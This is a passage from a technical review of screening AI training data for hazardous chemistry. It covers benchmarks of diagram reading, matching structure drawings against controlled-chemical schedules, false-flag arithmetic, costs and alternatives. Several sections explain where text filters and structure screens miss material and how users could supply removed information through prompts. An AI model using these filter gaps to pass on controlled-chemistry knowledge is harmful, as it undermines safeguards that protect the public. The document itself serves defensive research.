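| Relationformer | 2,000 synthetic, with symbols placed at random | about 33% |
| Relationformer | 665 synthetic, with layouts based on real diagrams | 63.8% |

The score is a form of average precision. A connection counts only if the program finds the parts at both ends and correctly identifies the type of line.

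Prasad and Mahapatra attribute the rise from 33% to 64% to more realistic layouts. This is plausible, since randomly placed symbols don't form the clusters found in a real plant. But the test consists of only 12 diagrams, all from one plant design, and the 665 training diagrams are altered versions of the same 12. The network was therefore trained on layouts much like those in the test, and would probably score lower on a different plant.

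Better tests are hard to build because plant operators treat their diagrams as confidential. The 12 test diagrams are the only public set of real plant diagrams with every connection labelled.

### General models find parts more reliably than connections

General multimodal models can attempt the same task without special training, though early ones did badly. *FlowExtract* (2026) cites a test on 13,858 flowcharts in which models such as GPT-4V and Claude 3 found the boxes reasonably well, but none had an F1 score above 0.30 for the connections.

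Newer models do much better. *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generated 19,200 diagrams of six kinds, including food webs, electrical circuits and map routes, and tested models on 1,200 of them. GPT-5.6 had an F1 score of 96.8% for the parts and 81.1% for the connections.

A model can make serious errors even at that score. Suppose it finds all seven parts of the salt-water set-up and lists six connections, but connects the tap to the flask instead of the condenser, which would run cold water into a hot flask. Five of the six connections are right, so the F1 score is 83%, slightly above GPT-5.6's average.

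Training on such diagrams helps smaller models a great deal. Guo and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to list all the parts first, then the connections starting from about three parts at a time. Its score for connections rose from 46% to 92%. As with structure drawings, good results on synthetic images carried over only partly to real ones. On two groups of real diagrams from another benchmark, the trained model scored 69% and 53%. The best models without this training did better, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 81% on the first group and GPT-5.6 scoring 69% on the second.

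Zhu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on two industrial diagrams. It identified 86% of the parts in one and 78% in the other, but only 56% and 59% of the connections. They then split the task between two copies of the model. The first listed the labels in the drawing. The second worked out the connections without seeing the drawing, using the list, a short description of the process and a document of general design rules. This raised the scores for connections to 81% and 74%. Without the design rules, the second copy identified only 50% and 38%.

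The better scores therefore came from knowing how engineers usually connect such parts, not from following the lines. Someone who understands distillation could connect the seven parts of the salt-water set-up without seeing the drawing. This knowledge is enough for ordinary arrangements, but a model that relies on it may replace an unusual arrangement with the usual one. The result also suggests that a drawing of a standard set-up adds little to a parts list for a reader who already knows the field. The exact scores come from only two diagrams and could easily differ on others.

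Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, measured how much such errors matter to someone using the diagram. They asked Qwen3.5-122B questions about 240 flowcharts. The model answered 87% correctly when given the true connections as text, but fewer than 30% when given the image. The comparison is partly unfair, because some answers depended on labels that were in the text but not printed in the image.

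A narrower comparison, limited to questions about which boxes come directly before or after a given box, avoids most of this problem. The model answered 86% and 95% of these correctly from a list of the true connections, but only about a quarter from a list it had extracted from the image. Over all questions, the accuracy gap between the two lists grew from 39 percentage points for charts with up to ten boxes to 85 points for those with 21 to 40. A school sketch with seven parts would be at the easy end of this range, while many industrial diagrams are larger than any of the charts.

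None of these studies used drawings of laboratory apparatus. *Enginuity* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes even engineering diagrams as under-evaluated compared with documents and charts.

### Laboratory photographs

Most tests of how well models understand laboratory set-ups use photographs. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2025) built and photographed set-ups for the benchmark MaCBench, described in *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*. Four models from 2024 recognised the equipment in 77% of cases on average, but were right in only 46% when they had to reason about a set-up, for example to compare the hazards of two similar ones.

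Alampara and colleagues also found that the models were weak at spatial reasoning about drawings of molecules and crystals. For example, the models identified the relationship between two molecules with the same formula in 24% of cases, about ten percentage points above the random baseline. It is plausible that they would also struggle to follow the tubes in an apparatus drawing, but the benchmark did not test this.

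Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BEAKER*, tested 28 models on 1,000 questions about images and videos from real laboratories. Chemists and robotics experts wrote all the questions, and three other chemists answered them for comparison:

| Task | Best model | Chemists |
|---|---|---|
| Identify equipment and reagents | 66.7 | 96.7 |
| Judge how an apparatus is set up | 65.0 | 93.3 |
| Recognise the state of an experiment | 61.7 | 93.3 |
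| Mark the exact part to operate, such as a valve | 34.5 | 88.0 |
| Recognise an operation in a short video | 82.4 | 94.4 |

The first three tasks have only 60 multiple-choice questions each, so a difference of a few points between models means little. The gap between the models and the chemists, however, is much too large to be chance. Models that specialise in chemistry did no better than general ones.

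The best model in BEAKER identified equipment less reliably than the average model in MaCBench. Experts removed BEAKER questions that a model could answer from superficial cues such as colour, and BEAKER also asks about reagents, so the lower result doesn't show that models got worse.

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tests whether models can work out what a chemist should conclude or do next from photographs, instrument readings and other records of an experiment. Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%. The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. On a subset of 100, five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%. When Li and colleagues replaced the images with ones from other experiments, the models' average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, which shows that they were using the images.

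The best model was 28 points behind the chemists in judging a set-up in BEAKER, but only two points behind the PhD-level group in LabOPBench. The tests differ in many ways, but the results fit a pattern in which models contain a good deal of knowledge about laboratory work but are less able to identify exactly what is on the bench. Neither test included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

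*Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The study used 1,207 computer-generated scenes that look like photographs, each with a scene graph, which is a written list of the objects, their condition and their relations to each other. Seven models detected hazards much better from the scene graph than from the image.

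The graph gave the models some help by labelling certain objects with their hazards, such as "flammable". LLaVA-NeXT, a small and fairly old model, had an F1 score of 0 with the image and 0.72 with the full graph. It still scored 0.54 when the researchers removed the hazard labels. A list of objects and relations is thus useful to a model even without hazard labels, if someone or something can produce it.

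### Laboratory drawings

The closest test of models on laboratory drawings is *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which uses 473 multiple-choice questions with images from the US National Chemistry Olympiad, a school competition. Some of the images show apparatus. GPT-5 answered roughly 90% of the apparatus questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.5% in the local exams but 77.1% in the national ones, and GPT-4o got just over half.

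These scores are much higher than those for photographs, but the questions require less information from the image. A question about the salt-water set-up might ask at which end the cooling water should enter the condenser, which a model could know from a textbook without looking at the tubes. The results show that good models can handle exam questions about apparatus, but they don't show that the models could list every part and connection.

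*A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,951 figures from 205 materials-science papers. The figures are of 49 types, including apparatus diagrams. The current tasks are to classify figures, extract tables, write summaries and answer questions. In a harder test, models could be asked to list every part and connection in the apparatus diagrams, with their answers scored using Guo and colleagues' method. Diagrams of school set-ups would work equally well, and software could draw them in many styles with the right answers already known.

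### Why text filters and structure recognition miss these drawings

The labels in the salt-water drawing are words such as "flask", "condenser" and "tap", which are common in school chemistry books. Even if a text filter receives these labels, adding them to its keyword list would remove most practical chemistry from the training data.

Specialist recognisers such as DECIMER don't help with apparatus schematics either, because they are designed to recognise atoms and bonds. A program that extracts structure drawings from a page should skip a drawing of a flask. If it doesn't, the recogniser may process the outline of the glass as a molecule. A developer who transcribes every structure drawing in a corpus would therefore still have the apparatus schematics as plain images.

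Even an accurate list of parts and connections would be hard to check. Software can convert a molecule to an InChIKey and look it up, but laboratory set-ups have no such identifier. Prasad and Mahapatra used a similar code, the Weisfeiler-Lehman hash, to find duplicates among their synthetic diagrams. This hash repeatedly combines each part's label with those of its neighbours, then condenses the result into a short code. Identical graphs get the same code, but adding a second thermometer to the flask would normally change it, even though the set-up would still distil salt water.

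Unlike a molecular graph, which identifies a substance, the graph of an equipment set-up doesn't determine what is in the flask. The same connections could describe the distillation of many different liquids. To judge whether a drawing conveys hazardous knowledge, a filter would also need information about the contents, which the drawing may not give.

How much this gap matters depends on the drawing. Textbooks describe ordinary glassware, so a model trained without sketches of it would still learn from the text how the parts fit together. Industrial diagrams contain far more detail, but Alimin and Schweidtmann point out that they are often confidential, so models may not have been trained on them. The gap is probably most serious for published drawings of unusual equipment that the text describes only briefly. D'Souza and colleagues argue that scientific figures, including apparatus schematics,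 are often the main record of the evidence, but they don't measure how often this is true of equipment.

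## Screening drawings by the structures they show

A molecule, unlike a laboratory set-up, can be looked up in a database. A program can convert a structure drawing into a molecular graph and compare it with a list of controlled chemicals, even if the text calls the molecule only "compound 3". Such programs are now fast and cheap enough to screen a whole training corpus, but no AI developer appears to have reported doing so.

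### From a page to a decision

Suppose a developer rehearses with a harmless target and tries to remove every drawing of aspirin and its close relatives. The screen would work like this:

1. A detector finds the structure drawings on each page and cuts them out.
2. A recogniser converts each drawing into SMILES.
3. A chemistry library puts the molecule into a standard form. For example, it replaces the sodium in sodium salicylate with hydrogen, which gives salicylic acid, and then calculates the InChIKey.
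4. A program compares the result with the list.
5. If it finds a match, it removes the page or sends the document to a reviewer.

In the invented paper on aspirin's breakdown, this would identify both aspirin and salicylic acid from the scheme alone.

A screen can tolerate more misreadings than a program that extracts reactions. Extraction fails if any molecule in a scheme is wrong, but one correct match is enough for a screen to flag the document. If a paper has three drawings of aspirin and the recogniser has a 60% chance of reading each one correctly, the chance of at least one correct reading is 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%. This assumes independent errors, so the true chance is probably lower.

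The first two steps already work on a large scale. *MolParser-Mobile* used them to collect its ten million real training drawings and kept only those on which three recognisers agreed. Developers' accounts of their training data don't mention the remaining steps. *MindVL*, for instance, lists no image filter for chemistry.

### Why a list of names is not enough

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, lists controlled chemicals in three schedules. *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023), from the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, explains why customs officers struggle to check shipments against such lists by name. One chemical can have many synonyms, and its salts, mirror-image forms and isotopically labelled versions have their own names and registry numbers. Some entries also cover a whole family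 of chemicals, defined by a common scaffold and the groups that may be attached to it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, publishes a database of individual scheduled chemicals. OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database 2022* (2022) lists 35,849 of them and notes that a complete list is impossible because the treaty covers whole families of chemicals.

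A family rule works like a Markush structure. The aspirin-based one from the first section allows hydrogen or acetyl on the ring oxygen. Suppose a rule also allows any alkyl group with up to six carbons on the acid group. (An alkyl group is a chain, branched or not, of singly bonded carbons and their hydrogens.) There are 33 such groups, so the rule covers 2 × 33 = 66 substances. With no limit on chain length, it would cover infinitely many.

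To apply the rule, software looks for the scaffold in the molecular graph by trying to pair each scaffold atom with an atom of the same element in the molecule, so that every bond in the scaffold also exists in the molecule. If this works, it checks which groups occupy the variable positions. Methyl salicylate passes because it contains the scaffold and has a hydrogen and a methyl group in the right places. Paracetamol fails because its ring has no acid group. An InChIKey can't be used for this because it is a hash of the whole molecule and gives no information about the parts.

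Someone also has to translate the legal text into screening rules, a problem that *The Pistoia Alliance Controlled Substance Compliance Service* (2015) describes for companies that work with controlled drugs. The US law on drug analogues is the hardest to translate because it defines "analog" in deliberately vague terms. Chemical families with a defined scaffold are easier to encode.

### Costanzi's tools for trade controls

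Stefano Costanzi, a chemist at American University, has led the development of two tools that match chemicals by structure. His group developed the first, the NCCT, with the Stimson Center. It uses commercial desktop software to store the chemicals and families from eight control lists as structures. When a user enters a name, registry number or structure, the software converts the entry into a standardised structure and searches for a match.

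The project team tested this prototype in 2022 with information from randomly selected, anonymised customs declarations, according to the Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024). The prototype could find matches quickly under the right circumstances, but it wasn't ready for customs officers. It could not extract the chemical from a form or process many entries at once, and testers had to look up some information in other databases. Participants in two later workshops, who included officials from 13 countries, wanted tools that were affordable and could work offline.

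American University has since released Costanzi's Chemical Match Finder, a free web application with its own matching software. It converts names and other identifiers into structures and checks them against several lists, including the Convention's schedules.

Both tools were built for people who check one substance at a time. A corpus screen would match structures in much the same way. It would get them from a recogniser, so it could skip converting names, but it would have to process millions of structures without supervision.

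### SubGrapher searches without full recognition

A patent drawing with variable parts has no InChIKey, and even a good recogniser such as MarkushGrapher-2 misreads nearly half of these drawings. *SubGrapher* (Morin, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) looks for smaller pieces without recognising the full structure. It searches the image for 1,534 functional groups, such as an acid or an ester group, and 27 carbon backbones, such as a benzene ring. It marks where each one is and links those that overlap or nearly touch. It then produces a fingerprint that records how many of each piece the drawing contains and how close together the pieces are.

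To compare two fingerprints, Morin and colleagues calculate

$$s = \frac{\lVert f_1 - f_2 \rVert}{\lVert f_1 + f_2 \rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. Identical fingerprints give 0, and fingerprints with nothing in common give 1. Suppose the program divides aspirin into a ring, an acid group and an ester group, and salicylic acid into a ring, an acid group and an OH group. Each piece counts as 10. Without the smaller entries for closeness, s = √(10² + 10²) / √(20² + 20² + 10² + 10²) ≈ 0.45. But 3-acetoxybenzoic acid has the same three pieces as aspirin, so only the entries for closeness could distinguish the two.

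These are the F1 scores for finding the right functional groups:

| Program | Japanese patents | Very large molecules | Markush structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRA | 81 | 97 | 74 |
| DECIMER | 86 | 86 | 10 |
| MolScribe | 94 | 90 | 86 |
| SubGrapher | 92 | 97 | 88 |

SubGrapher ranks first or close to first on every set. Its lead over MolScribe on the Markush set means little because that set has only 74 drawings.

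Morin and colleagues also tested whether the fingerprint could find a particular molecule among 500 similar ones, using distorted drawings of close relatives of five substances, including camphor and cholesterol. On average, the right drawing ranked 95th. The best of the other methods ranked it 138th, but 95th is still too low to identify a molecule reliably. A developer could use SubGrapher to draw up a shortlist, particularly of Markush structures, and leave the decision to a more exact method or a chemist. Morin and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms it would produce in a large, mixed collection.

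### Why most flags would be wrong

Hazardous drawings are presumably very rare in a general corpus, so even an accurate screen would mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose one drawing in 100,000 is of concern, and the screen catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.00001 \times 0.8}{0.00001 \times 0.8 + 0.99999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.074$$

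or about 7%. In a corpus of ten million drawings, 100 would be of concern. The screen would flag 80 of them, along with 1,000 harmless ones.

All three inputs are guesses, but some published results help to judge them. On BioVista, a benchmark of 11,212 molecules from 500 papers, MolParser-Mobile read 80% of the structures correctly and MolScribe read 46%. But a detector has to find the drawings first. *VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older detector located 36 of 41 structures in a check of 20 figures. Together these rates would give about 70%, so reaching 80% overall would require a better detector or documents that repeat the same structure.

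The rate of wrong flags depends on how often a drawing is misread as a listed chemical. The CAS registry, the largest registry of chemicals, has over 290 million substances, and OPCW's 35,849 scheduled chemicals are equivalent to about one in 8,000 of them. If one drawing in five were misread and the errors were spread randomly across the registry, about 0.0025% of drawings would be wrongly flagged. Real misreadings resemble the original molecule, so wrong flags would be concentrated among molecules similar to the listed families.

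The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the share of drawings that are of concern, which nobody seems to have measured. If one drawing in 10,000 were of concern, about 44% of flags would be correct. A tenfold drop in the rate of wrong flags would have the same effect.

### What a second review stage changes

A second stage could run several recognisers on each flagged drawing and check whether they agree. In *VERDICT*, Guan and colleagues tested this with DECIMER, MolScribe, MolNexTR and a model of their own on 263 journal drawings. The most common answer was right for 196 drawings and wrong for 67. Requiring at least two recognisers to agree left 191 right and 24 wrong answers, and requiring at least three left 135 right and two wrong.

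If flagged drawings behaved the same way, the 1,080 flags would change as follows:

| Condition for keeping a flag | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Two of four programs agree | 78 | 358 | 18% |
| Three of four programs agree | 55 | 30 | 65% |

The 65% in the last row is based on only two errors, so it is a rough figure. The calculation also assumes that every wrong flag comes from a misreading. If a family rule is too broad, a flag can be wrong even when the programs agree on the molecule.

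The stricter condition loses 25 of the 80 correct flags, which is a large loss when people could check every flag. At one minute per flag, a chemist would need 18 hours for the whole list. For a billion drawings, the same rates would give 108,000 flags and about 1,800 hours of work, roughly a year for one person. Agreement between programs is therefore more useful for deciding which flags to check first than for discarding any. The developer should limit access to the list, because it would bring together the material the developer wants to keep from spreading.

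A general model can help with drawings on which the recognisers disagree. When no two recognisers agreed, GPT-5.5 was right 40% of the time, compared with 10% for the recognisers' chosen answer. When at least two agreed, GPT-5.5 did worse than they did. A second stage would still miss the 20 drawings of concern that the screen never flagged.

### What it would cost

MolParser-Mobile reads 1,520 drawings a second on one consumer graphics card, so ten million would take under two hours. Its developers estimate that eight such cards could read a billion drawings in about a day. Fang and colleagues' fastest version of the original MolParser, from 2024, reads about 130 a second. On an ordinary server processor, MolParser-Mobile reads 78 a second, so ten million would take a day and a half.

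Finding the drawings takes longer than reading them. Guan and colleagues' detector produced 31,776 cut-outs from 2,600 articles, or about 12 per article, so ten million drawings would come from roughly 820,000 articles. At 14 pages each, those articles would have 11.5 million pages. The detector that comes with MolParser-Mobile takes 3.1 milliseconds per page on a modest data-centre chip, or about ten hours in total. This excludes the time needed to load the files and convert the pages to images, which could easily be longer.

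The four-recogniser check takes about one GPU-hour per thousand drawings, so it would take 10,000 GPU-hours for the whole corpus but only about one for the 1,080 flagged drawings. GPT-5.5 cost around $5 for 263 drawings. At that rate, it would cost about $20 for the flagged drawings and almost $200,000 for the whole corpus.

A company that trains large models could easily afford the two-stage version. The text filter that O'Brien and colleagues built took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or nearly 2,900 GPU-hours. Chemists' time and the work of writing and testing the family rules would probably cost more than the computing.

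### Other ways to handle chemical figures

The simplest alternative is to drop every chemical figure. This needs a detector but no recogniser or list of substances, so it works equally well on substances that no list covers. If the developer also drops equipment diagrams, it removes the apparatus schematics that screening by structure misses. But if one drawing in 100,000 is of concern, the corpus would lose 99,999 harmless drawings for each hazardous one. Guan and colleagues write that millions of structures appear in papers and patents only as drawings. A text-only model would lose nothing extra, but the loss would be severe for a multimodal model meant to help chemists.

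Developers can also transcribe the figures before the text filter runs, so that they could keep the harmless chemistry in a form any language model can learn from. Document parsers increasingly support this, and the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* includes exact match on structure drawings among its standard tests. An ordinary text filter may not recognise bare SMILES, so the developer should either look up each molecule and add its name, or apply the family rules directly to the notation, which combines transcription and structure screening into one process.

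*Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026) reports that a conventional parser with layout detection costs about $970 to $1,350 per million documents. Parsers that use a generative model to write out each page cost 10 to 14 times as much.

Transcription also adds errors to the training data. *Debate, Not Voting* (2026), a paper on combining weak recognisers, argues that a wrong structure in a chemical database is worse than none because users can't see the mistake. It advises against using such systems without human review or a reliable way to withhold doubtful answers. A screen that only flags drawings avoids this problem because misread notation never enters the corpus.

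A third approach is to have one model judge the text and figures together. This could separate a paper on treating poisoning from one on making the poison, even if both contain the same drawing. *Trust the Model* (Toibazar, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) uses a small multimodal model to filter image-text pairs, but for quality rather than hazards. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a moderation model for text and images. Its developers found that public datasets for image moderation are fewer, smaller and narrower than those for text, and they had about 4.5 million multimodal training examples, compared with 45 million from open text datasets.

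Labelled examples of hazardous chemistry figures would be even scarcer, and few organisations should hold a large collection of them. A general model may also recognise that a figure shows a molecule without correctly identifying it. It is probably best to use the structure screen to find candidates, then give the joint model the page and the recogniser's output. The compute-intensive joint model would then run on about a thousand documents instead of the whole corpus.

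### Safety gained and chemistry lost

The screen improves safety only where it catches documents that the text filter would have kept. Suppose 100 documents contain drawings of concern and the text filter already removes 90 of them. A screen that catches 80% of the remaining ten would remove eight more. The gain would be larger for collections of images with short captions, where the text filter has little text to check.

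Wrongly flagging 1,000 of ten million drawings would remove 0.01% of them. If the developer removes whole articles with 12 drawings each, the loss could reach 0.12%, but it would not fall evenly. If all the wrong flags came from one branch of medicinal chemistry with 100,000 drawings, removing whole articles could cut up to 12% of that branch's drawings. Materials chemistry would probably lose less, unless its compounds resemble a listed family, but dropping all chemical figures would harm it badly. SES AI, the battery company behind *VERDICT*, built it partly to recover structures from papers for its own materials database.

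Even a correct match doesn't prove that a document is hazardous. Some listed chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, and papers on detection, treatment and safe disposal need to show them. Automatic removal would delete this protective research too. Human review of flagged documents would prevent most of these losses with little effort, and it would also correct the errors in the affected branch of medicinal chemistry.

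### Inference and prompts

A capable model might not need the missing drawings. If it learned enough general chemistry from the rest of the corpus, it could infer how a substance behaves from related compounds, or guess a plausible route to it from similar reactions. Someone could also supply the missing information in a prompt, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested used such information well.

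A company that runs its own model can partly solve the problem of drawings supplied in prompts by applying the same screen to images that users upload. The four-recogniser check takes only about three and a half seconds per drawing. Nobody can enforce this screening on an open model that people run on their own computers, but filtering the training data can still prevent the model from providing information the user doesn't already have.

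The more serious objection is that models could infer the removed material, because inference should become easier as models improve. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were not meant to compete even with the best models of their size, so they are weak evidence of what a leading model could reconstruct. A single structure is probably easier to reconstruct than a tested series of reactions with its conditions and failures, which suggests that a screen should prioritize reaction schemes. Developers could test inference safely by removing aspirin and its relatives from both text and drawings, training models of several sizes on the rest, and asking each one how to make aspirin.
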